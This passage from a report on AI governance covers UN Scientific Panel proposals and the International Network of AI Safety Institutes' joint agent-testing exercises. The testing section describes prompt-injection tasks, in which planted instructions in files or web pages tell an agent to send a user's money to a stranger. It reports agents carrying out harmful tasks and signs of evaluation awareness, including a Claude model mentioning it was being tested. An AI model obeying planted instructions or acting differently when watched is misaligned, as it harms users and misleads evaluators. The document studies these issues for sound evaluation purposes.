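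The threshold protects the experts less than it seems to. Oweke's bloc of 134 countries makes up about 69% of the UN's 193 members. If the council's composition matched the UN's, the bloc would hold about 28 of the 40 seats, just enough to amend the report on its own. In practice, though, those countries disagree on many issues. As another safeguard, the working groups would release their drafts without needing the council's consent, so readers could see what governments had changed.

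Morse and colleagues propose stricter rules on conflicts of interest than the UN adopted. Current employees of governments or companies could not join the expert committee, nor could consultants who earn significant sums from either, but former employees could. To keep the companies' knowledge, the proposal would allow up to three experts with ties to industry in each working group. Separate councils for industry and civil society would meet the experts at least three times a year, and each could add footnotes if its members agreed unanimously.

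Several current panel members, including those who work for Microsoft and Google DeepMind, could not have joined such a committee. Ukraine objected to the Russian member, and UNRIC reports that Ukraine's delegate claimed this member helps to manage a leading state-owned bank. If he does, his ties to government and industry would each make him ineligible.

Morse and colleagues took most of this structure from older organisations. The International Civil Aviation Organization has a council of 36 states that appoints an expert commission, which oversees technical working groups. At the International Atomic Energy Agency, a board of 35 states approves updates to safety standards, and important matters need a two-thirds majority. The dissenting footnotes resemble the reservations that states attach to treaties. Morse and colleagues rejected the IPCC's consensus rule because it would be too slow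 for an annual report.

These precedents show that governments can oversee experts without doing the technical work. They are weaker evidence that governments can amend a scientific assessment and keep it credible. The aviation and nuclear agencies maintain standards that airlines and reactor operators need, so states have practical reasons to cooperate with them even when they dislike a decision, but a report about AI gives states no comparable reason to cooperate.

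### Two reports instead of one

Pouget and colleagues doubted that any single report could satisfy everyone. Wider participation brings in more topics and more disagreement, and both slow the work down. They therefore proposed two reports from separate organisations.

The UN would produce the slower of the two reports. Scientists and governments would write it together over several years, much as they do at the IPCC, and it could cover benefits as well as risks. The negotiation would be part of the value, since many of the officials involved would also work on AI policy at home. At least once a year, another organisation would publish a narrower report on the risks of the most advanced systems. Independent academics would control its text, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions.

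The paper compares three possible hosts for the annual report. The safety institutes had the closest links to AI developers, but most countries had no institute. The OECD had long experience of yearly expert reports, but its 38 members are mostly wealthy and Western-aligned, and China would be unlikely to join as an equal. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was the most independent and inclusive, but it often depends on project funding. The host and the UN could share advisers and hold joint events. Neither report should have to wait for the other, because a dispute in one process could then delay both.

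The General Assembly instead created an annual report by independent scientists within the UN. Pouget and colleagues had advised against a purely scientist-led UN process because it might dilute the discussion of AI's risks and lose the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

So far the prediction about dilution looks wrong. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) make the opposite complaint, that the panel's members emphasise advanced AI and catastrophic risk and give much less space to the harms of existing systems.

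Legitimacy is harder to judge. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), a machine-generated record of the General Assembly's briefing on 19 June 2026, shows delegates as different as those of Iran, France and China praising the panel. But the report had not yet come out, so they risked nothing by praising it. Delegates also wanted incompatible things, with China asking for practical, actionable recommendations and India warning the panel against prescribing policy. If governments had helped to write the report, they would have had to settle this disagreement earlier.

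The annual report that Pouget and colleagues had in mind already existed in an early form. The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. It has a chair, a team of expert authors and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and organisations. For the interim edition of May 2024, the advisers could comment on drafts and record dissent, but the chair had full control of the text. Ireland's adviser recorded concern that the tone was "excessively negative".

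The arrangement allowed quick work and kept disagreement visible without giving any government a veto. It was politically weak because Britain set the procedures alone and most of the countries involved were rich. The report also covered only general-purpose AI and mostly its risks, which matter less to governments mainly worried that their people will have no access to AI.

### One scientist, two reports

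Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. At the June briefing, Britain's delegate asked how the panel would avoid duplicating the earlier work. Maria Ressa replied that the Safety Report had been an important source and that the members had "relied upon the synthesis" in it.

There was a good practical case for this, since the members had little time to write the preliminary report. Bengio had already led a large international team through the same literature. Starting again from nothing would have left the members less time for subjects the Safety Report does not cover, such as farming or minority languages. Pouget and colleagues had themselves recommended that the two processes share some experts. Bengio also has less power at the UN, where he shares the chair with Ressa and cannot overrule the other members.

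The drawback is that readers lose an independent second opinion. Suppose the UN panel's report and the Safety Report each have a 10% chance of being wrong about some claim. If their authors worked independently, the chance that both were wrong would be 1%. If the panel's members adopted the Safety Report's conclusion, it would still be 10%. The actual chance is somewhere in between, because the panel's members read other sources and could object, but readers can't tell where.

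The overlap may also influence which subjects get attention. Tucker and colleagues say that the preliminary report's emphasis mirrors the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They do not doubt these members' integrity, but they want an account of how the panel chose and ranked its topics. Bengio is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer forms of AI, so he has a professional stake in how seriously governments take the risks. Pouget and colleagues warned that if the UN relied too heavily on one outside report, some states might feel excluded and reject the result.

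The overlap probably helped on balance in 2026, when the alternative was a thinner report. Lack of time will be a weaker justification for the first comprehensive report in 2027. The panel could keep most of the benefit by marking the findings that rest on the Safety Report and having someone other than Bengio lead their review.

### Rules the members wrote for themselves

Governments at the IPCC and IPBES set the rules of procedure, including how authors handle conflicts of interest and who approves reports. Oweke explains that the negotiators of the UN Panel could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the rules to the co-chairs and vice-chairs. Participants in a February 2026 meeting on AI diplomacy had called for clear rules on authorship, review and decision-making, according to the *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026).

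The vagueness reflects a dispute over how much influence governments should have. Developing countries wanted more say over nominations and a limited way for governments to guide the panel's administration. Richer countries opposed letting governments guide the administration at all. In the June 2025 draft, the UN General Assembly's negotiators gave weight to governments' nominations and limited how many members could come from one country. In July they dropped the nominations and instead limited how many could come from one employer or institution. The final text has both limits and restores the nominations.

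Bengio described the members' working methods at the June briefing. They divided themselves into seven groups by ranking their preferences, and anyone could read another group's drafts or attend its meetings. Each group had a volunteer facilitator with no extra say over the text. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each of the seven, handled urgent decisions. Most members attended two or three meetings a week.

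They also had to decide what to do if one member rejected a conclusion the others accepted. After drafting, every member could read the whole report and either sign off or refuse, and the report would state any refusal. Nobody refused. Members could therefore record their dissent, much as governments could in footnotes under the Oxford proposal, but they could not stop publication.

Tucker and colleagues think the panel's members smoothed over disagreement that they were supposed to document. The sign-off rule does little to prevent this, since members who have negotiated a softer sentence have no reason to dissent from it later. Bengio told the General Assembly that the panel sometimes kept to points on which "a sufficient majority" agreed, but did not say how large that majority was. The critics ask the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, its method for weighing evidence and its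 level of confidence in each finding.

Those requests are reasonable and would be easy to meet. The critics also want records of the deliberations, which is more difficult. According to Ressa, the panel has confidentiality arrangements and strictly limits who can see its documents. These rules protect members whose governments or employers might punish them for what they say. A scientist from an authoritarian country may argue more freely if officials at home can't read the minutes. Summaries that omit names would be a sensible compromise.

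### Interests, money and staff

The panel is better protected from governments than from companies. Oweke counts four of its 40 members as working mainly for large American technology firms, even though nearly all the negotiators wanted to keep such firms from influencing it. At the June briefing, the European Union asked how the panel manages these conflicts of interest and keeps members' employers out of its discussions. Ressa pointed to the continuing disclosures the resolution requires and said that members raise concerns about undue influence openly within the panel.

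The phrase "within the panel" is the weak point. Tucker and colleagues found no declarations by individual members in the preliminary report. They compare this with the practice of three other organisations: the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' forms in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps the forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. The critics favour publishing declarations and having a committee that can exclude members from particular decisions. An employee of a company that sells AI agents could still explain how the agents work, but could not help judge whether a benchmark for them was fair.

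The preliminary report names its funders but not the amounts or conditions. They are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. Tucker and colleagues would prefer a common pool of money to national donations, so that no government's gift pays for a particular piece of work, though they do not claim that donors influenced the findings. (Their article discloses that Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and that the article's publisher has received Omidyar money.) The panel does need donations. At the June briefing, Bengio asked governments to keep paying for meetings in person, after one in Madrid had helped the members finish on time. The request is awkward because he is supposed to inform those same governments without fear.

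Accounts of the panel's staffing also differ. Oweke writes that governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat. UN agencies compete for shrinking donations and for control of AI policy, so the negotiators preferred to draw on a working group that spans many agencies. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that this office and its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinate the secretariat, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The staff support the panel at its request and do not direct its scientific work. Tucker and colleagues still want a firmer separation between the panel and the office, because the office has its own policy agenda.

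None of this is evidence that anyone has distorted the panel's findings. But the remedies are a small burden compared with the damage that a single undisclosed payment or interest could do, and the members can adopt many of them without a new resolution. Only the General Assembly could give governments a formal part in the report, and the case for that is weaker because it would slow the panel down and let governments bargain over its findings.

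### The proposals and the resolution

The table compares the main proposals with the text that the General Assembly adopted as resolution 79/325.

| Feature | Proposal | Resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of members | Morse and colleagues: UN officials prepare a list and a council of 40 governments approves it | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people, with due consideration to governments' nominations, and the General Assembly appoints them |
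| Writing | Morse and colleagues: 15 to 20 experts write the annual report, with help from four working groups | The 40 members write it and may form working groups as needed |
| Approval and changes by governments | Morse and colleagues: two-thirds of the council can amend or adopt the text, and any council member can add a footnote | No provision; the co-chairs hear governments' views up to twice a year |
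| Division of work | Pouget and colleagues: a slow UN report with governments and a separate annual report by scientists | One annual report by the panel, with thematic briefs; no mention of the International AI Safety Report |
| Risk data | The Global Observatory: global assessment first, then data from observatories and national bodies | The panel analyses existing research; no duty on governments to report data to it |
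| Rules of procedure | Oweke: transparent decisions on procedure and rigorous methods for choosing evidence and reviewing drafts | No detailed rules |
| Ties to companies and governments | Morse and colleagues: no current ties on the expert committee, and up to three experts with industry ties in each working group | Members may have such ties but must disclose conflicts of interest; no more than two members may share an affiliation |
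| Handling of conflicts | Tucker and colleagues: public declarations, a standing committee and rules for excluding members from decisions | Continuing disclosure, with no explicit duty to publish it and no committee |
| Funding | Tucker and colleagues: pooled contributions, with amounts and conditions made public | Voluntary contributions, made public; no requirement to pool them |
| Secretariat | Tucker and colleagues: a firewall between the scientific work and the UN's technology office | Support from across the UN system within existing resources; no firewall |

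## The view that national technical institutes should build the tests

Better rules would make the UN Panel more trustworthy, but they would not give it the engineers it needs to build and run tests. Testing an AI agent can involve building a simulated office, connecting the agent to it, running the agent hundreds of times and reading what it did. Several governments already employ people to do this work. Supporters of this view would leave it to them, and the panel could assess their results like any other research. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham used his trip to the UN General Assembly in September 2026 to seek a leading role for the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

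The first practical reason for national institutes to build the tests is that testing is expensive. In a recent trial by several institutes, each attempt at a task could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. With 119 tasks and ten attempts at each, testing one model in one configuration could use almost 3 billion tokens, and people then had to analyse the logs. Few organisations without a computing budget and permanent technical staff could do this regularly.

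Institutes can also get access to models before the public does. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access before and after release, as Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The British institute had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch. A company may well share an unreleased model with a government laboratory it knows but refuse to share it with a UN body that has staff from rival states.

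This access depends on goodwill, however, because the American agreements were not legally binding. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. It dropped the policy in October. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that testing would go ahead but said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". UK AISI is the best-funded institute of its kind, so smaller institutes can't count on their access either.

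### The Network and its change of name

The institutes already have an international organisation, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's mission statement (2024) describes the members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety.

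In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The United Kingdom became coordinator and still holds the role in 2026.

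The new name describes the members' joint work more accurately, since they compare ways of measuring AI systems and do not certify them as safe. It may also have been easier to accept for the Trump administration, which in June 2025 had already turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points the members agreed on in San Diego. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, and publish enough about their methods for others to repeat it. They should choose settings that suit the purpose, which may be to find a model's best or typical performance. They should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts, and report each evaluation separately. Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings. Evaluators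 should also estimate their uncertainty, imitate real conditions of use, and consider how a system behaves in different languages and cultures.

Few evaluators would object to any of this. The five questions that the participants left open are more revealing, because the answers would require someone to spend money or give up secrecy. The participants did not settle whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the property it measures could lead to harm, or what evaluators should do first when time and money are short. They also left open how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems instead of models alone. For AI agents, the last question is the most important, because an agent is a model inside a harness.

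### Two trial runs with chatbots

The members' main joint activity has been a series of testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot in November 2024 that tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot as a proof of concept. According to slides by Korea AISI, the benchmarks covered school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages, and the main lesson was that institutes had to align their methods before they could compare results.

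Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published the first results in February 2025 as *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The testers ran Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages to see whether safeguards held outside English. They found that scoring was partly subjective, translations were imperfect and automated scoring had limits. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, followed in June. It does not list the United States, which had helped lead the pilot, as a participant.

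### Testing agents for leaks and fraud

The third exercise tested agents, and its participants call it the largest the members had run. About 70 people from nine of the ten members contributed, again without the United States. They first published results in July 2025, and the full account, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), appeared six months later. The models tested are therefore at least 15 months old, and their scores are a poor guide to what agents do today.

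Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers assembled 156 tasks, about half on each risk. They adapted most of them from seven public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud such as phishing and impersonation. The testers also prepared 132 simulated tools, so that an agent could appear to send money or email without any real effect. The institutes then translated everything from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

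The tasks put the agent in three situations:

- A malicious user orders it to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. It passes only if it refuses outright.
- An honest user gives it an ordinary task, but a file or web page contains a planted instruction, for instance to send the user's money to a stranger. It passes if the planted instruction fails, and it fails if it refuses the ordinary task.
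- An honest user makes a careless request, such as posting a batch of tweets of which one contains a password. It passes if it does the task safely or asks for clarification.

The testers used two models as agents. Model A was large, and its developer kept its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) private. Model B was smaller, and anyone could download it. The testers kept the harness simple, with few guardrails, to expose basic safety problems. They ran each model once in each language, which produced 156 × 9 × 2 = 2,808 records of an agent's reasoning, tool use and final answer.

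Human annotators judged whether each agent had passed. Two more models, C and D, judged the same records so the testers could see whether software could replace the annotators. The testers kept the models' verdicts off the main annotation sheet to avoid influencing the annotators.

By the human scores, Model A passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, with a mean of 46%. Model B passed 14% to 35%, with a mean of 23%. Across both models, the pass rate was slightly higher in English, at about 40%, than in the other languages, but this advantage came only from Model A. The pass rates for fraud and leaks were both around 35%.

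These scores are low compared with those in the second exercise, which used conversations instead of agents and had best pass rates of about 99%. The testers suggest that safety may be harder to achieve in agents, but warn that the two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data. Their caution is justified, and the way they defined a pass is another reason for it.

### Unsafe or merely incompetent

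For careless requests, an agent fails if it cannot use its tools, just as it does if it posts the password. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English went wrong during execution. The total used to calculate the overall pass rate also includes attempts that nobody could score, for instance because of a technical fault. Many failures were therefore not unsafe in any ordinary sense.

Incompetence can also make an agent look safer. The Canadian institute, which analysed the Farsi results, found that both models handled honest users' tasks better in Farsi than in English, even when someone had planted a malicious instruction. Its staff think the models were worse at following planted instructions in Farsi, and expect them to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. Elsewhere, agents passed because they copied a planted instruction as ordinary text without recognising it as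 a command, which shouldn't reassure users.

Separate scores for the three situations solve part of the problem. In Hindi, Model B scored 26% overall, but it passed 31% of the tasks with a malicious user and only 11% of those with a planted instruction. A firm whose agent reads mail from strangers needs to know the second figure. Seah and colleagues recommend reporting each situation separately, and the French institute calls the combined rate extremely difficult to interpret.

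Another limitation is that the tests were run only once in each language. If the true pass rate is 46%, chance can move the result on 156 tasks by about 8 percentage points in either direction. A gap of 5 or 6 points between two languages therefore means little, though chance cannot explain the difference between Model A's 57% and Model B's 24% in English. The 57% is itself uncertain, because two institutes with the same records can apparently produce different numbers. The Canadian appendix gives 57.1%, but the French appendix gives 60% for what seems to be the same quantity, possibly because the French left out the attempts nobody could score.

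The annotators also disagreed about what was harmful. They had to decide whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Some forced such cases into pass or fail, while others more readily marked them as impossible to score.

The testers also saw signs of evaluation awareness. One task required the agent to invent an identity and use it to apply for an American social security number. The agent complied, but described its work as a simulation and advised using such simulations responsibly. In English alone, the testers noticed at least two such cases with Model A and five with Model B. They attribute many of these cases, but not all, to unrealistic tools.

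### Can software do the judging?

On this evidence, institutes should not yet automate scoring, even though human scoring is slow for those that want to test every new model. Model C disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of the records, depending on the language, and Model D on 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports averages of about 23% and 28%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

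The judge models made some crude errors, such as classifying a user's request to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one as harmless. In another case, a judge model noted that the agent had begun a harmful task but still recorded an outright refusal. More often, the judge models and the annotators disagreed over subtler cases. For example, when an agent started on a harmful request and then stopped to ask a question, the annotators counted this as partial compliance, but some judge models counted it as a pass.

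The judge models were more lenient than people in most languages, although both models were stricter in Mandarin. A lenient judge can badly inflate a result. Suppose people would pass an agent on 46% of its tasks and the judge model disagrees with them on 23%. If every disagreement favoured the agent, the published pass rate would be 69%. In practice some would cancel out, but a reader who saw only the automated score could not tell how many.

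The need for local knowledge supports the case for institutes in several countries. The Indian bank transfer system in the Hindi tasks, the right-to-left script in Farsi and the Kenyan fraud scenarios all required people who knew the place or the language. Machine translation could produce a first draft, but it left mismatches between tasks and tools, some of which made the tools fail.

### The cybersecurity tests

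The second half of the exercise measured capability, not safety. UK AISI led it and ran the tests with the European Union's AI Office and Australia. Two publicly downloadable models, E and F, attempted security puzzles in which they had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by breaking into a system or decoding a file. The puzzles came from two existing benchmarks, Intercode with 79 tasks and the much harder Cybench with 40. The code for Cybench came from CAISI, so the United States contributed indirectly.

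The testers gave each agent ten attempts per task and varied one setting at a time to see which settings change a result. They then fitted a statistical model to estimate each setting's influence while allowing for differences between tasks.

| Setting | What the testers tried | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Intercode and Cybench | The largest by far: success of about 57% to 68% on Intercode and 8% to 11% on Cybench |
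| Temperature (how random the model's output is) | Five values from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values; Model F hardly changed |
| Token limit | 2.5 million and 5 million per attempt | Almost no extra successes from doubling the limit |
| Instructions | Two versions designed to prompt more explicit reasoning | Scores fell slightly; no significant effect in the statistical model |
| Tools | No Python tool, or no command-line tools | No significant effect in the statistical model, but the agents used far more tokens |
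| Attempts per task | Up to ten | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off |

Most settings mattered little, which surprised the testers. This was partly because the agents easily worked around the changes. When they lost the Python tool, for example, they ran Python from the command line. On Intercode, this raised token use about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. The testers used only two models, so the finding may not apply to others.

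The testers think Model F may have been less sensitive to temperature than Model E because they had used two other settings to limit Model F to more likely words, but had not limited Model E. An institute that reported the temperature but left out those two settings could attribute the difference to the models themselves.

The published findings also contain a mistake. Three analyses in the paper by Seah and colleagues show Model E getting worse as temperature rises, and in one of them its average Intercode score falls 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. Yet the list of key findings attributes the decline to Model F and calls Model E largely unaffected, and UK AISI's summary repeats this. Someone probably swapped the labels. Because the models are anonymous, outsiders can't rerun the test to check.

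The logs were more informative than the scores. Model E repeated a failing plan until it ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench. Model F gave up early in about 40% of its failures. A user would want to know this, since an agent that stops early costs less to run than one that keeps repeating a failing plan.

The logs also exposed faults in the tests. The instructions for one Intercode task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of it. In another task, the agents could not download a file that a person could open in a browser, and both models failed all ten times. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. A more capable model would probably have found another way to solve many of these tasks, so the faults did not cause every failure. But they can make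 an agent look less able to hack than it is, which is more dangerous than overestimating its ability.

On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not on others, and Model E did so on 39. If behaviour in the leak and fraud tests was similarly erratic, a single run per language was not enough to distinguish a safe agent from one that passed by chance. The Korean institute did repeat these tests five times at each of eleven temperatures, with Model A as the agent and the two judge models scoring. It found no significant difference between temperatures, but this does not show how stable the human scores are.

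### Claims about methods, none about models

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources writes in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) that the participants aim to improve test methods, not to rank models. Seah and colleagues do not name the models, and they ask readers to focus more on patterns of behaviour than on exact figures.

They advise testers to make tools realistic, agree in advance on how to score ambiguous tasks, and examine everything the agent did as well as the outcome. For cybersecurity, they propose trying a few representative tasks first to find good settings, setting the token limit above the point where extra tokens stop helping, and checking that the agent has everything it needs to complete each task. They call these "potential" best practices, and that caution seems right because the conclusions come from only two models.

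Keeping the models anonymous makes cooperation easier, because no developer or government has a bad score to dispute. But it also means the results can't help the health ministry choose between two agents. Anonymity also conflicts with a principle the members endorsed in San Diego a few months after first publishing these results, that others should be able to replicate an evaluation.

The exercise provides good evidence for one part of the case for institutes, because people from nine members found errors in public benchmarks, translations and automated judges that a single laboratory might have missed. It provides much less evidence for the part about access. The tasks came mostly from public benchmarks, anyone could download at least three of the four models tested, and nothing in the design seems to have required a special relationship with a developer. A well-funded university consortium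 could probably have done the same work.

### Guidance for outside testers

The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first joint guidance when they met in Seoul in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* takes third-party evaluators, meaning testers who don't build the model and may not belong to a government, through an evaluation step by step.

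An evaluator first decides why the test is needed and defines precisely what it should measure. The evaluator then surveys existing benchmarks, checking what each one is supposed to measure, whether it is too easy or too hard, and whether its questions may have appeared in models' training data. The guidance warns that automation can lead people to measure whatever a machine can score, so the evaluator should decide deliberately whether to automate the grading. If a model does the grading, people should check a representative sample of its grades.

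The evaluator then writes down the whole procedure. The evaluator must score every model by the same rules but can give different models different instructions. Identical instructions are fair for testing how models respond to a certain prompt. They can mislead when the test is meant to measure the best each model can do, because the same prompt may suit one model and confuse another.

To find a model's best performance, the evaluator may have to try many prompts and settings, which risks tuning them to the particular questions in the test. The guidance therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets: a handful for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30%, which nobody should look at beforehand, for the final result.

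This is sound practice, but it leaves small benchmarks with few items for the final test. Suppose the auditor of the invented office agent split 200 staged invoices this way, with 4 for exploration, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final test. If the agent leaked nothing in one attempt at each of the 50, its true leak rate could still be as high as about 6%, compared with 1.5% if all 200 had been used for the final test. The guidance does call the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more.

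The remaining steps concern running the test. Evaluators should label each version of their code and start with small runs to catch bugs. They should keep full logs and record every setting, including who hosts the model, because a model's performance can vary by host. Afterwards they should report uncertainty and read transcripts, especially those of failures and odd results. They should check whether models cheated, for example by searching for the answers online, or mentioned being tested, though according to the guidance a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

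The document deals mostly with capability and excludes tests of propensity and safeguards, so it covers only one of the three kinds of test needed to judge an agent's safety. It also excludes agent evaluations, although it says many of its practices apply to them and refers readers to other publications. It does not cover how to build a new benchmark or interpret results. A government that wanted a common test of whether agents leak bank details would still have to do most of the work.

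The members know this, and in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), UK AISI names agents as a particular focus of the next round of guidance. Individual institutes have also begun to answer the questions left open in San Diego. Singapore's has written about testing whole systems in realistic environments. Canada's argues for as much openness as possible, except for details that would help someone build a weapon or break a safeguard. France's advises testers with little money to ask first which decision a result could change, and to begin with cheap tests. The members have not yet adopted these views as common practice.

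### What the Singapore Consensus adds

A broader group reached similar conclusions about measurement in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 scientists, officials and company employees from 13 countries contributed. They met in Singapore in May and published in July. They include people from Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Alibaba and Huawei, although China does not belong to the Network.

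They describe AI auditing as a still immature field, with consistent gaps between agents' benchmark results and what agents do reliably in practice. Current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. The worst behaviour a tester finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do, so most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the danger.

The contributors say that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has already damaged real tests. They cite Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, which found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that the results were not reliable evidence of how well its goals matched its developers' intentions. Possible remedies include removing the clues that reveal a test and watching for suspicious behaviour during it.

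For agents, they want evaluation reports to record the system's version, its environment, the task, the method used to bring out its abilities, the success criteria and the assumptions that connect the result to a real risk. Such details can change a score, as a wrong file name did in the third joint exercise.

The contributors also suggest a "double-blind" arrangement that could ease the dispute over access. The evaluator could test a model without being able to copy its weights, which would protect the company's property. The developer would not learn exactly which tests the evaluator ran, which would protect the tests from memorisation. The contributors consider secure auditing technically possible, but the engineering remains to be done and nobody has settled how much access each kind of test needs.

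The most useful claim for international cooperation is that some safety research is an "area of mutual interest", in which rivals lose little by sharing. The contributors compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information. They count risk thresholds and some evaluations as areas of mutual interest. This is plausible for a test of whether agents leak passwords, but less plausible for a test of how well they break into computers, because a good test of attack skills can also help someone train a better attacker.

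The document sets research priorities but does not establish a common test. It is also not a fully independent check on the UN Panel's preliminary report, because Bengio helped lead both and both draw on the International AI Safety Report.

### Ten members and 193 states

Most of the world has no seat in the Network, which is the obvious objection to leaving the tests to it. The European Union counts as one member, so the ten members cover 35 of the UN's 193 states. Kenya is the only African member, and China, India and all of Latin America are outside the Network. If these institutes decide what a safe agent is, the other 158 governments will have to accept a definition they did not help write.

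The institutes would probably reply that they don't claim to speak for anyone. Their guidance is voluntary and public, and they wrote it for testers both inside and outside the Network. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, both software for running tests, are available to others. A committee of 193 states would not have found an error in a file name any faster, since such an error is the same in every country. They could add that they tested agents in Hindi, Farsi and Telugu although India and Iran are not members. States outside the Network may still lack the means to use these tools.

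The reply is convincing on technical questions, such as how many attempts to run or how to check an automated judge, but weaker on what to measure and what counts as harm. Whether an agent that unblocks a website has done something unsafe is a political question, and a government that censors the internet will answer it differently from one that does not. In the joint exercise, the annotators had to settle such cases among themselves.

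National institutes also serve national governments. According to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*, CAISI assesses both American and "adversary" AI systems, and its predecessor's staff had been encouraged to work on expanding America's position in AI. Even if its tests are excellent, neither the Chinese nor the American government is likely to accept the other country's institute's verdict on its own country's models.

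In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Rebecca Finlay (2026) calls for strengthening the institutes and linking their work to the UN Panel, so that a wider group helps define what to measure and how. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI and contributed to the Singapore Consensus, does not say how the link would work, but the panel's mandate would allow a modest version. The institutes would run the tests, and the panel would assess their methods and point out whose languages, risks and values they had overlooked.

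This would require more openness from the institutes than they have shown so far. The panel could not properly assess a test if the testers withheld the logs and the names of the models tested.

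## The view that the UN should back common assessments and oversight

People who want a larger role for the UN mostly accept that technical institutes will keep running the tests. They object that each institute chooses its own tasks, test harness and definition of harm, which makes one country's results hard to use in another. They want governments to agree through the UN on a common basis for these choices, and many also want someone independent to check what testers and companies report.

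Part of the case for common assessments is practical. Suppose the company that sells the invented office agent has customers in 30 countries, and each country has its own test for leaks of bank details. The company has to pass 30 tests, which may differ on whether emailing an account number to the firm's own accountant counts as a leak. Governments also cannot pool results from different tests. If each country makes 200 attempts and the true leak rate is 5%, one country can measure the rate only to within about 3 percentage points either way. With a shared test, the 30 countries would have 6,000 attempts and could measure it to within about half a point.

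The remaining arguments are political. If an American and a Chinese institute ran the same test on the same model and found similar leak rates, neither government could easily blame the other's methods. Countries without an institute would at least have had a say in what those rates mean.

### From New Delhi to Bridgetown

António Guterres argued for common tests in 2026, his last year as Secretary-General. At India's AI summit early in the year, he said that a start-up in New Delhi could expand abroad with confidence if "the benchmarks are shared", according to The Statesman's *UN chief Guterres calls for Science-led global AI governance* (2026). When he opened the Global Dialogue in July, he asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, according to the United Nations text of his speech.

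AP's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) reports that a journalist asked the Secretary-General in September why he did not hold an AI summit during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. He replied that there was no time to prepare one properly, but that a serious summit made sense "at the right moment". He thought it essential that governments, companies, scientists and civil society take part. He also wanted the countries with the most advanced AI to talk to one another and agree on some guardrails.

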